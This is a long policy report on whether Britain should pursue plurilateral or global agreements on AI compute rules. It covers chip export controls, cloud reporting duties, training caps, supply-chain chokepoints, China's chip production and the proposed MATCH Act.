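# Choosing between plurilateral and global coordination on AI compute regulation

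## Compute rules and the forms that agreement between states can take

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. A compute rule is any public rule that works through it, such as an export control on chips, a reporting duty on cloud providers or a limit on training runs. Chipmakers, chip owners and chip users are often in different countries, so a government that wants such a rule soon has to consider other governments. It can seek a plurilateral agreement, which binds a limited number of states, or a global regime, which is open to every state and aims to bind all those capable of the activity it regulates, including the United States and China.

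Britain is close to facing this choice. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might outrun human control, and that he wanted the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for the compact, on human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit, none of which is a cap on training. When more than 70 MPs and peers asked for a ban on superintelligence in September, the government replied that this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

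If ministers changed their minds and wanted a limit on very large training runs, the long computations that produce the most capable models, they would have to decide which states to ask first. The United States is the obvious choice because many of the largest developers are American, but President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Ministers could instead ask the states whose firms make the chips to restrict sales to buyers who keep to the limit. They could also start with governments that already favour more oversight. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Or they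 could stay with the G20, which includes China, and accept its timetable, though Burnham himself conceded that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit of November 2027, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* in The Straits Times.

### What an AI chip is, and why governments can regulate it

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "AI chip" to mean a high-end data-centre chip for AI work. These chips developed from graphics processors, which AI researchers began using in earnest around 2010 to 2012 because they carry out many simple calculations at once. Training a model consists of a vast number of such calculations. A program runs through a body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, a little at each step. More weights and more data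 mean more calculations, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP is far too large for one chip. An H100, a widely used AI chip from the American firm Nvidia, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at best, so a single one would need 10^11 seconds, or more than 3,000 years. Twenty thousand would need about two months, and longer in practice, because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for one another. Sastry and colleagues, writing in early 2024, put the usual number of chips at tens of thousands. They explain that the compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, while computing power per dollar doubled only about every two years, so developers bought more chips to make up the difference.

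A developer needs compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue on four grounds that compute is the easiest of these to govern.

A large AI computing cluster is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling, and sits in a building that can cover several football fields and needs permits and a large power supply. An owner could still hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and an inspector who found the building would then have to determine what the cluster was running.

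Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, most crudely by unplugging the network cable. A published algorithm can't be withheld in this way. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, a method of encryption, and failed. Anyone can copy an algorithm at almost no cost and use it at the same time as everyone else, whereas a chip busy with one job is unavailable for another.

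Compute can be counted, because chips come in whole numbers and have a known speed and memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a tally by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the company that owns them and attributed about 1.1 million more to China. The rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. The tally therefore has a significant gap in ownership, but it is hard to imagine even a rough equivalent for talent or ideas.

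Finally, one to three companies do nearly all the work at several steps in the compute supply chain. They include the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch toolmaker ASML. These steps are chokepoints because the companies' governments can control them.

Sastry and colleagues grade compute "high" on all four properties and give no other input a "high" on any of them. They base the grades on their own judgement and warn that compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. A small specialised model can also be dangerous. Better algorithms lower the compute that a given ability requires, so a threshold that covers the right models this year may later miss equally capable ones.

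### Three families of compute rule

Export controls on chips and chip-making tools take effect before any model is trained. The state bans the sale of certain items abroad or requires a licence for it. The best-known case is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the US Commerce Department's export-control office. It covers advanced chips, computers that contain them and certain items for making semiconductors, and its main target is China. Such controls are attractive because officials can apply them without seeing inside data centres, but for the same reason they provide no information about what a buyer does with a chip after a lawful sale.

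Reporting duties on cloud providers fill some of that gap. Many AI developers rent their chips from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A know-your-customer (KYC) scheme obliges those companies to identify large customers and report certain uses, much as banks must under rules against money laundering. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, find that providers can probably use billing records and basic hardware data to estimate how much compute a job has used and to tell whether it is a large training run. To tell what data the customer trained on, a provider would need access to the customer's own code and data.

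The United States began to build such a scheme under Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, which directed cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs. Heim and colleagues think many states must adopt such a scheme for it to work, because customers could otherwise move their work to a country with laxer rules. This is an example of leakage, in which regulated activity or goods end up in places the rule does not cover.

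Limits on training runs are the most direct of the three. They apply to runs that use more than a set amount of computation, called a training-compute threshold. The effect of a threshold depends on what the law requires of runs that exceed it. Under Executive Order 14110, a developer who planned to pass 10^26 operations had to notify the government and could then go ahead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from researchers, prohibits all runs above 10^24 FLOP, a threshold one hundred times lower. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. To make the ban verifiable, the draft also prohibits keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. That much hardware costs about $500,000 at 2025 prices, which is well within a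 university department's budget.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a cap on large training runs as an imprecise way to reduce risk, because much of the danger may come from what developers do with a model after the main run. The case for a cap is that it might slow a race between states at a bad moment and leave more room for safety work.

In practice the families overlap. Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include export controls on AI chips and two include know-your-customer duties. A government that wants a cap on training may also end up negotiating over chip sales and cloud records.

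### Who is bound, who decides, and with what force

Koopmanschap and Barten divide an international agreement into rules, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and technical mechanisms such as chip tracking and inspections. Choosing a form of coordination mostly involves the rules and the institution. A government has to decide whom the rules apply to, who can adopt or change them, and whether they are legally binding.

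Groups of states make decisions in a few standard ways. Under consensus, a proposal passes only if no member objects, which gives each member a veto. Under majority voting, outvoted members must comply, so states rarely accept it on matters of security. Less formally, a lead state writes the rule and the others copy it into their own law, willingly or under pressure.

A treaty creates legal duties, but only for the states that consent to it. A declaration is a public promise, and a government that breaks one damages its reputation. The September call from 21 countries and the European Commission is a declaration, so it records a demand but doesn't oblige any signatory to test models.

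| Form | Whom it binds | Who decides | Law or declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state alone | People and firms under its jurisdiction, and some firms abroad through rules on goods | Its own government and legislature | Domestic law |
| Two states | Those two | Both must agree | Treaty or declaration |
| Plurilateral agreement | Members only | Consensus, a majority or a lead state | Treaty, matching domestic laws or declaration |
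| Global regime | The states that join; the aim is every state able to do what it regulates | Consensus or a majority, perhaps with a standing agency | Treaty if it is to bind; otherwise a declaration |

How many states join an agreement and how strongly it binds them are separate choices, so a treaty between two states can be strict and a declaration signed by nearly every state can change nothing. A plurilateral agreement can also include China. The G20, for example, is a limited group that contains both China and the United States. It works by consensus and issues declarations, so a Manchester Compact among its members would be a plurilateral declaration under the definitions used here, even if the language around it were global.

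A government can also use several forms at once or in sequence. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that it may be good to start with domestic US regulation and then try to expand it into international coordination. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a package by the researcher Haydn Belfield that uses most of these forms: domestic rules tied to compute, a US-led partnership of allies, an agreement on secure chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In April 2026, the same paper judged that international proposals on compute were still concepts or in early negotiation.

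### How one state's rule can apply to firms in another

As the first row of the table shows, even a state acting alone can bind firms in other countries. The United States does this through its foreign direct product rules, which apply US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made outside the United States falls under US export regulations if it is the "direct product" of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a product. The Bureau's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.

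Imagine a factory in Taiwan that makes an AI chip for a data centre in Malaysia, whose owner has its headquarters in China. The chip never enters the United States and no American company sells it. Under the version of the rule for advanced computing, the seller still has to go through three checks:

1. How did the factory make the chip? If one essential machine on the production line is the direct product of specified US technology, that is enough.
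2. What is the chip? It must appear among the advanced chips, computers and components on the US control list.
3. Who is it for? The rule applies if the seller knows that the chip will go to certain listed countries, or that the buyer, anywhere in the world, has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China or another country on a narrower list.

In this example all three conditions hold, so US regulations govern the sale. The seller must then work out whether it needs a licence, because some sales do not and others qualify for an exception. Taiwan's government has not agreed to anything. The duty falls on the firm, which has strong reasons to comply if it depends on American machines, software or customers.

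The United States has used the foreign direct product rule more and more. In October 2022 it widened the range of foreign-made items that need a licence when sent to 28 listed entities in China. By August 2024 a Bureau of Industry and Security table listed ten versions of the rule, some for particular goods and others for particular countries or buyers. The Bureau added two more that December and made 140 additions to its list of restricted entities, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

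The tool gives the United States a say over who may buy certain goods only while foreign factories rely on US technology to make them. It does not let Washington cap training in a foreign data centre that already has its chips. Other states can also adopt unilateral controls. China has proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including chip designs and computing clusters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

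### Three tests for any form of agreement

A government weighing these forms can hold each of them against the same three tests.

Achievability is the chance that the states a rule needs will agree to it in time for it to matter. Any estimate of achievability has to hold the rule's content fixed, because support can fall as the terms become more specific. Twenty governments might sign a statement in favour of limits, but only five of them might sign a text that sets a numerical limit and a penalty.

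Enforcement is the parties' ability to detect and penalise breaches of the rule. It covers cheating by members and leakage to non-parties, the states outside the agreement. For a British-sponsored cap on training, enforcement depends on who could inspect a data centre in a member state and what would stop a developer from renting chips in a country that never signed.

Fragmentation is the division of states into groups with incompatible rules, supply chains or institutions. Some of it exists already, so the test is how much an agreement adds or removes, and who bears the burden. For example, a cloud company in a country that imports its chips might have to report its customers to one group of governments while another group forbids it to share the same records.

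## How many states a rule needs

Keeping AI chips out of a hostile country would probably require only the few states whose firms make chips and chip-making tools, but a worldwide cap on very large training runs would need every state where such a run could take place, friendly or not. It makes sense to work out which states a rule needs before asking which of them would agree to it.

### Three ways in which efforts combine

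In economics, a public good is something everyone enjoys whether or not they helped to provide it. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that the amount provided is not always the sum of the contributions. He imagined a low, round island where each resident owns a wedge of land and builds the sea wall along its edge. The sea comes in over the lowest wall and floods everybody, so nobody gains when one resident builds higher than the rest.

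Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), sorted the problems that states face together along similar lines. Write g for what each state contributes and G for the amount of the good that all of them get:

- Total: G is the sum of every g. A tonne of carbon dioxide that a state doesn't emit helps the climate equally, whichever state it is.
- Best effort: G is the largest g. If one state can deflect an asteroid, the others needn't try.
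- Weakest link: G is the smallest g. Smallpox threatened every country as long as it survived in one.

When a good depends on the total of states' contributions, a small group produces a small benefit and can recruit more members later. When it depends on the best single effort, one capable state is enough. When it depends on the weakest effort, an agreement with a hundred members may achieve almost nothing if one state doesn't apply the rule. Compute rules fit these types only roughly.

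### Keeping chips from an outsider

Denying chips to an outsider looks like a weakest-link problem, because the outsider needs only one willing seller. The group of states that must cooperate can still be small, because very few can supply chips or the means to make them. These states have to stop the outsider from both buying finished chips and making its own. To block each route, they must close at least one step that the outsider can't do without, which requires every state that can perform that step to stop selling to the outsider.

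| Step | Home states of the leading firms | Position in 2025–2026 | What China has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography (EUV) | Netherlands | ASML is the only producer | No working machine of its own, and probably none before 2030 |
| Other chip-making tools | United States, Japan | A few firms in each speciality, such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron | Several makers, mostly of less advanced tools |
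| Advanced fabrication | Taiwan | TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip | SMIC, at about half of TSMC's transistor density |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it | About 1% of world supply |
| Chip design | United States | Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of AI compute; Google and Amazon supply much of the rest | Huawei, with under 4% of Nvidia's output |

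Lithography machines print the circuit pattern onto silicon. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, names ASML as the sole producer of the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. The entries for TSMC and Nvidia come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. China's share of the world's HBM in 2026 is roughly 1%, inferred from a model by Epoch AI. In that model, Nvidia takes 52% of the world's HBM and has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers. The estimate also uses Huawei's share of Chinese output, which is about three quarters.

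Market share is a poor guide to which states must join. TSMC dominates fabrication, but Samsung and Intel also run advanced plants, so if Taiwan alone refused to make chips for a customer, the work could eventually move to South Korea or the United States. EUV machines have no such substitute, so the Dutch government can block their supply by itself. In Barrett's terms, that is a best-effort good, at least until someone else learns to build the machines. The Dutch government can't do the same with older lithography machines, because Japan's Nikon also makes some. SMIC uses these older machines to make Huawei's chips, and allied governments disagree about how tightly to restrict them.

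A firm's headquarters and its factories may also be in different states. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and records each country's positions. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one of the activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position for its firms and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither being a firm's home state nor hosting its activities is enough on its own to give a government control. The US foreign direct product rules can bind a foreign firm without its government's consent, so fewer states have to agree, though firms in just as many states still have to comply.

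So a group of about five (the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands) can close both routes to the most advanced chips, and a smaller group can achieve much of the same effect. The weakest-link logic still applies within the group, because a supplier that joins late or lets goods slip through can undo years of the others' restraint. Epoch AI reports that Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, according to a teardown.

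### What China makes for itself

An outsider's own chip production limits what other states can achieve by denying it chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produced 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia sold 4.5 million. Its median estimates for 2026 are 1.5 million for Huawei and 5.9 million for Nvidia.

Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so the gap in computing power is wider than the gap in the number of chips. Measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing power on paper, Huawei's output for 2026 is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or about 6% at the upper end of Epoch's uncertainty range.

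Epoch built the 2026 estimate from the memory that Huawei could obtain:

- 750,000 chips use a slower type of memory that Chinese firms can supply.
- 430,000 use what remains of the foreign stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025.
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 use other smuggled HBM.

The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's plans but excludes other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, so China's full output is somewhat larger.

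Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then relied on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. But CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly, and on optimistic assumptions Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. McGuire also concludes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia.

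Fabrication also holds China back. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a September 2026 estimate that only 26% of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, compared with 90% of TSMC's.

The comparison on paper could overstate or understate Huawei's gap with Nvidia. Huawei's software is less mature, so users get less performance from its chips than the specifications suggest. But Huawei links far more chips into a single system, and its output looks better when measured by memory bandwidth, at 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028 instead of 1%. Huawei is still far from parity, which supports the view that a few suppliers can keep a large, capable state far behind, though people dispute whether the controls also speed up China's efforts to replace foreign suppliers.

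### Where the world's compute is, and what a reporting duty would cover

For a reporting duty on cloud providers, where chips are and who owns them matter more than where they were made. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips. The estimate rests largely on customs records, which work well here because Taiwan packages and ships nearly all advanced AI chips. In the first half of 2026, the US share of new compute rose to 78%, according to a Taiwanese news report (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many of them are less powerful chips.

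An older method adds up known clusters one by one. Using it, Epoch AI put the United States' share of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 at about three quarters and China's at 15%. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the European Union's share at 5%.

The two methods agree on the United States but differ on China, where the evidence for both is weak. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. The cluster list is incomplete elsewhere too. A chart by Abecassis and colleagues shows 1.4 million H100-equivalents in the United States, China and the rest of the G7 combined, whereas Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million.

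China's total compute is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled compute came to 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of everything China had, which implies a total of about 2 million. But its range for the smuggled part alone is 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* treats the question as unanswered and tries to count every chip China has procured by any route, while a companion article by Nick Corvino estimates the total from the compute Chinese models need.

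If the aim of reporting is to learn how much training is happening and who is doing it, the benefit depends on how much of the world's training the rule covers, and a small group of states can start at once. The United States alone would cover most of it. US ownership of data centres abroad might extend that coverage a little further, since Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, some of it outside the country. China would add another 10 to 15 percentage points, and any other state probably only a few.

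Even a scheme whose members held 95% of the world's compute would leave plenty of room for a developer who would rather not report. The other 5% of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents is 855,000, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs only about 29,000 for 100 days. The developer could rent them without moving its staff because, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes, a cluster's location doesn't determine who uses it.

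An October 2023 survey by Lehdonvirta and colleagues gives some idea of the choice such a customer would have. It found that six large cloud companies had data-centre regions in 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI-relevant GPUs. The survey counted regions rather than chips, and many of those regions were too weak for a large training run, since only the Netherlands offered H100s outside the United States. The count is also three years old, and the market has grown enormously since. A reporting duty meant to measure compute therefore depends on how much the participating states cover in total, while one meant to catch violators depends more on the states with the weakest rules.

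### A cap on training, and who could break it

A worldwide cap comes closest to a pure weakest-link problem. If the danger is that anyone trains a certain kind of model, restraint by a hundred states doesn't make up for one that allows it. The agreement needs to bind only the states capable of training such a model, because the others couldn't break the cap.

The island analogy also leaves out the incentive not to participate. Nobody on Hirshleifer's island profits from a low wall, but a state outside a cap might gain an advantage over those inside it. Barrett puts such cases in a separate category, mutual restraint, with nuclear testing as an example. Mutual restraint requires full participation, as weakest-link problems do, but each state has more reason to stay out.

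To see which states are capable, take a run of 10^26 FLOP. In a real training run an H100 might deliver 4×10^14 operations a second, less than half its peak. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so:

10^26 ÷ (4×10^14 × 8.64×10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

At the earlier price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips alone would cost about $900 million. Few states have that many chips in one place, but the number of states that do is growing. Abecassis and colleagues list Jupiter, a German public supercomputer with 24,000 GPUs, which could finish the run in about four months if its chips performed like those in the example. They also describe plans for five European sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) describes a deal to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

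China already has far more than the example needs. On paper, Huawei's estimated output for 2026 alone is thirty times that amount. Training on Huawei's chips is harder than this figure suggests. Epoch AI recounts that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on them, couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. But China also has many Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI expects that Chinese developers can use domestic chips at a cost penalty when they must. Holding China to a few per cent of Nvidia's output may slow it down a great deal, but China could still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, so a cap at that level needs its consent.

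### How better algorithms add to the list

The example assumes fixed algorithms, but algorithms keep improving. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, after three years the same capability takes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times less compute. The run would then need 3.7×10^24 FLOP and about 1,070 chips instead of 29,000.

The rate itself is uncertain. Egan uses a halving of the required compute every eight months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, give the same central estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The result is very sensitive to that range:

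| Time for required compute to halve | Efficiency gain per year | Chips needed after three years | Cost of the chips at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8× | about 4,900 | $150 million |
| 8 months | 2.8× | about 1,280 | $40 million |
| 7.6 months (the worked example) | 3× | about 1,070 | $33 million |
| 5 months | 5.3× | about 200 | $6 million |

Even in the slowest row, many governments and a large number of companies could afford the run. In the middle rows, the cluster would draw between one and two megawatts before cooling, compared with about 36 for the original, so it would also be much easier to overlook. Chips are improving too, and if computing power per dollar keeps doubling every two years, the $33 million falls to about $12 million. At that point the rule would have to bind most states that can import AI chips or host a commercial data centre, so the list of necessary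 states, which began with the United States, China and a few others, would be close to global.

These figures may overstate the spread. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, find that much of the measured gain between 2012 and 2023 came from the switch from older recurrent networks to the transformer, a model design whose advantage grows with compute. On their account, progress for small models has been far slower than the averages imply. A newcomer with a thousand chips might therefore wait longer than three years, though Gundlach and colleagues don't suggest that the gains stop.

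To keep covering the same capability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold from 10^26 to about 3.7×10^24 FLOP over those three years. This helps explain why the draft treaty on superintelligence sets such low limits. At the speed assumed here, the 16 H100s that the draft allows outside monitored facilities would take almost five years to reach its limit of 10^24 operations. Limits this low leave room for algorithms to improve, but nearly every state would have to apply them.

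### Does it matter, if the frontier keeps moving?

One can object that this argument gives too much weight to older models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that a gain in efficiency lets more people reach a given level of capability, but also lets those with the most compute go further than before. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, should therefore tend to appear first among the largest developers, so a small group of states that covers those developers may cover what matters most.

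Recent data support the objection. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the industry's. If the largest training runs started at 10^26 FLOP and grew at that rate for three years, each would need the equivalent of 1.85 million H100s for 100 days. Very few states could host that much hardware. The leading models also come from very few states. In a chart that the writer Dror Poleg built from Epoch's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all estimated frontier training compute.

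How far this helps depends on the danger. If the main fear is of capabilities that nobody has seen before, or of one state pulling decisively ahead, then rules should focus on the frontier, and two states have most of it. If the fear is of a fixed ability, such as giving useful help to someone who wants to make a pathogen, then a model with that ability remains dangerous even after better models exist elsewhere. The leaders may gain a limited time to prepare defences, which can be best-effort goods, since one country's vaccine or software patch can protect many others.

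A lead in compute delays followers for only a limited time. A follower with 1/R of the leader's compute can reach the leader's present capability in roughly ln R ÷ ln(a × h) years, where a is the factor by which efficiency improves each year and h is the factor by which the follower's own compute stock grows each year.

If R is 27 and a is 3, a follower that buys no more chips needs three years. A follower whose stock also grows 2.5 times a year needs about 20 months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of quarterly chip sales has grown at that rate since 2024. China has roughly a seventh of the US total, so on the same assumptions it would need between 12 and 22 months, if both countries devote the same share of their compute to their largest run.

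The formula also assumes that the follower learns the leader's methods, which often happens quickly. Egan notes that DeepSeek released R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, with about the same performance. Egan also notes that methods spread faster when developers publish model weights or train on another model's outputs.

The objection is strongest for rules that let the frontier advance, such as reporting or testing duties. The United States could apply these to its own developers, and they would catch most new capabilities early even if nobody else joined. But a cap stops the members' frontier from advancing. If a small group held its own training runs at 10^26 FLOP while others kept buying chips and improving their algorithms, its lead would shrink every year. After the one to three years in these examples, the group would have to bring in the states that were catching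 up, restrain them some other way, or give up the cap.

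## Whether the states that make chips and chip-making tools will agree

The United States and about four of its close partners could cut a country off from the most advanced AI chips. Their record of working together is mixed, even though a group this small looks easy to organize. The Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales of chip-making tools to China, but the United States acted first, and one important gap took almost two years to close. By early December 2026, the US Congress was close to passing a law that would impose American rules on both countries if they didn't tighten their restrictions, and several European governments had publicly opposed it.

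### From CoCom to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, the United States and 16 allies ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It kept arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, from the Soviet bloc. According to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, members updated shared lists of controlled goods and coordinated their licensing decisions. CoCom was informal and voluntary, but under the Battle Act of 1951, a country that let controlled goods through to the Soviet bloc could lose all American military, economic and financial aid.

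CoCom dissolved after the Soviet Union fell. In 1996 a wider group of 33 states, including Russia, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 members. They agree on a list of arms and dual-use items, but each state controls those items under its own law and decides for itself which exports to license. *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that members have no means of making one another comply.

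The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, and Russia has repeatedly blocked additions to its export control list since 2022. The other members can't expel Russia, because the arrangement has no expulsion procedure and Russia would have to vote for its own removal. Even without a veto, the process is slow. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* reports that members hold one plenary meeting a year and can take up to three years to add a technology. Taiwan isn't a member, though it applies similar controls.

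### A way around the Russian veto

In 2024 many members stopped waiting and acted on their own. Between February and August, France, Britain, Canada, Italy and Spain all introduced or tightened national controls on advanced technologies, most of them covering semiconductors or quantum computing. On 6 September the US Bureau of Industry and Security gave other countries an incentive to do the same. Its new rule controlled certain emerging technologies but included a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls, so companies can export listed items there without applying for individual licences.

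CSIS counted 11 eligible countries at the time, nine in Europe plus Japan and Australia. The exception covered 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for every one. The method needs no treaty, secretariat or vote, so Russia can't obstruct it. A state joins by changing its own law and gets easier trade with the United States in return. But a state with little interest in that trade, or a lot of business elsewhere, has little reason to join. CSIS expected that the United States might go back to rules that reach firms abroad ("long-arm" measures) if its partners didn't adopt equivalent controls.

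Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta argue in a June 2026 paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that the old export control regimes are still useful. They accept that Russia has blocked several major proposals at Wassenaar since 2022. But members continued to do technical work there on controls for semiconductors, quantum computers and additive manufacturing, and afterwards adopted those controls at the national and EU levels. Wassenaar's lists are also the main reference for many states outside it, and proposals to replace it have gained little support.

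The national controls of 2024 support this, since governments could hardly have produced such similar lists in a few months without earlier joint work. But such a forum depends on its leading members attending. Bromley and Maletta cite reports that in March 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and reduced staff contact with foreign governments.

### How the allies came to restrict chip-making tools

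American officials had reason to doubt that allies would forgo sales to China. In the 1990s China started Project 909, a programme to develop its own chips. CSIS recounts that Japanese, Dutch and German firms sold it sensitive tools before US regulators had finished discussing whether to license sales by American companies.

Early US pressure on the Dutch, which required only one state to agree, was more successful. In 2019 the Dutch government stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in the partisan opinion newsletter Amuse on X, claims that the machine contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale itself, so US officials showed the Dutch prime minister an intelligence assessment instead.

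The US rules of October 2022 went much further, barring exports to China of chip-making equipment with US components if it would help Chinese firms make chips below 14 nanometres. The United States issued the rules before its allies had agreed to similar ones, though Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, expected an agreement within nine months. In the meantime, the rules cost American companies money. Applied Materials cut its sales forecast for the quarter by about $400 million, and its shares and those of two other American toolmakers, Lam Research and KLA, fell by more than 18%. CSIS warned that foreign manufacturers might also "design out" American parts to escape the rules. ASML's chief executive at the time said Chinese customers could already find alternatives to some American tools in Japan and Europe.

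In 2023 the United States agreed with the Netherlands and Japan to ban sales to China of the most advanced immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines and to require licences for older models. DUV machines are less precise than extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, but a chipmaker can expose the same wafer several times to print finer patterns. SMIC uses this slow and wasteful method to make Huawei's AI chips.

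The Dutch controls of 2023 covered only the most advanced DUV machines. Just Security reports that older models could effectively be sold without a licence until the Netherlands extended its rules in September 2024, 23 months after the American ones. This may be slightly overstated, because Amuse on X cites an ASML statement that responsibility for licensing two of these models passed from the American government to the Dutch one that month, which implies that some sales already needed American permission.

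Chinese firms bought heavily in either case. They accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The article cites an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines. The total has more than doubled since the end of 2023, so over half of the machines arrived after the deal.

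The delay doesn't explain all of this. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) says Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, a period that runs well past September 2024. Many of the machines also make ordinary chips for cars and consumer electronics. The allies had agreed to require licenses for the older machines, and governments can still grant them.

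The Netherlands and Japan had not agreed to stop servicing chip-making machines already in China. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers may not service equipment in Chinese plants known to make advanced chips, but the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may, even if nobody could now lawfully sell those plants the same tools.

### What the MATCH Act would do

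In April 2026, a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to try to close these gaps. The bill would write many existing US controls on chip-making tools into law and press allied governments to match them.

One of the two tool restrictions in the Senate version of the U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would stop some tools from going to any buyer in China, except existing plants that belong to foreign companies. These tools include every immersion DUV machine, several kinds of etching and deposition equipment, and any other tool that China and similar countries can't yet make well enough and in enough volume to meet 75% of their own demand.

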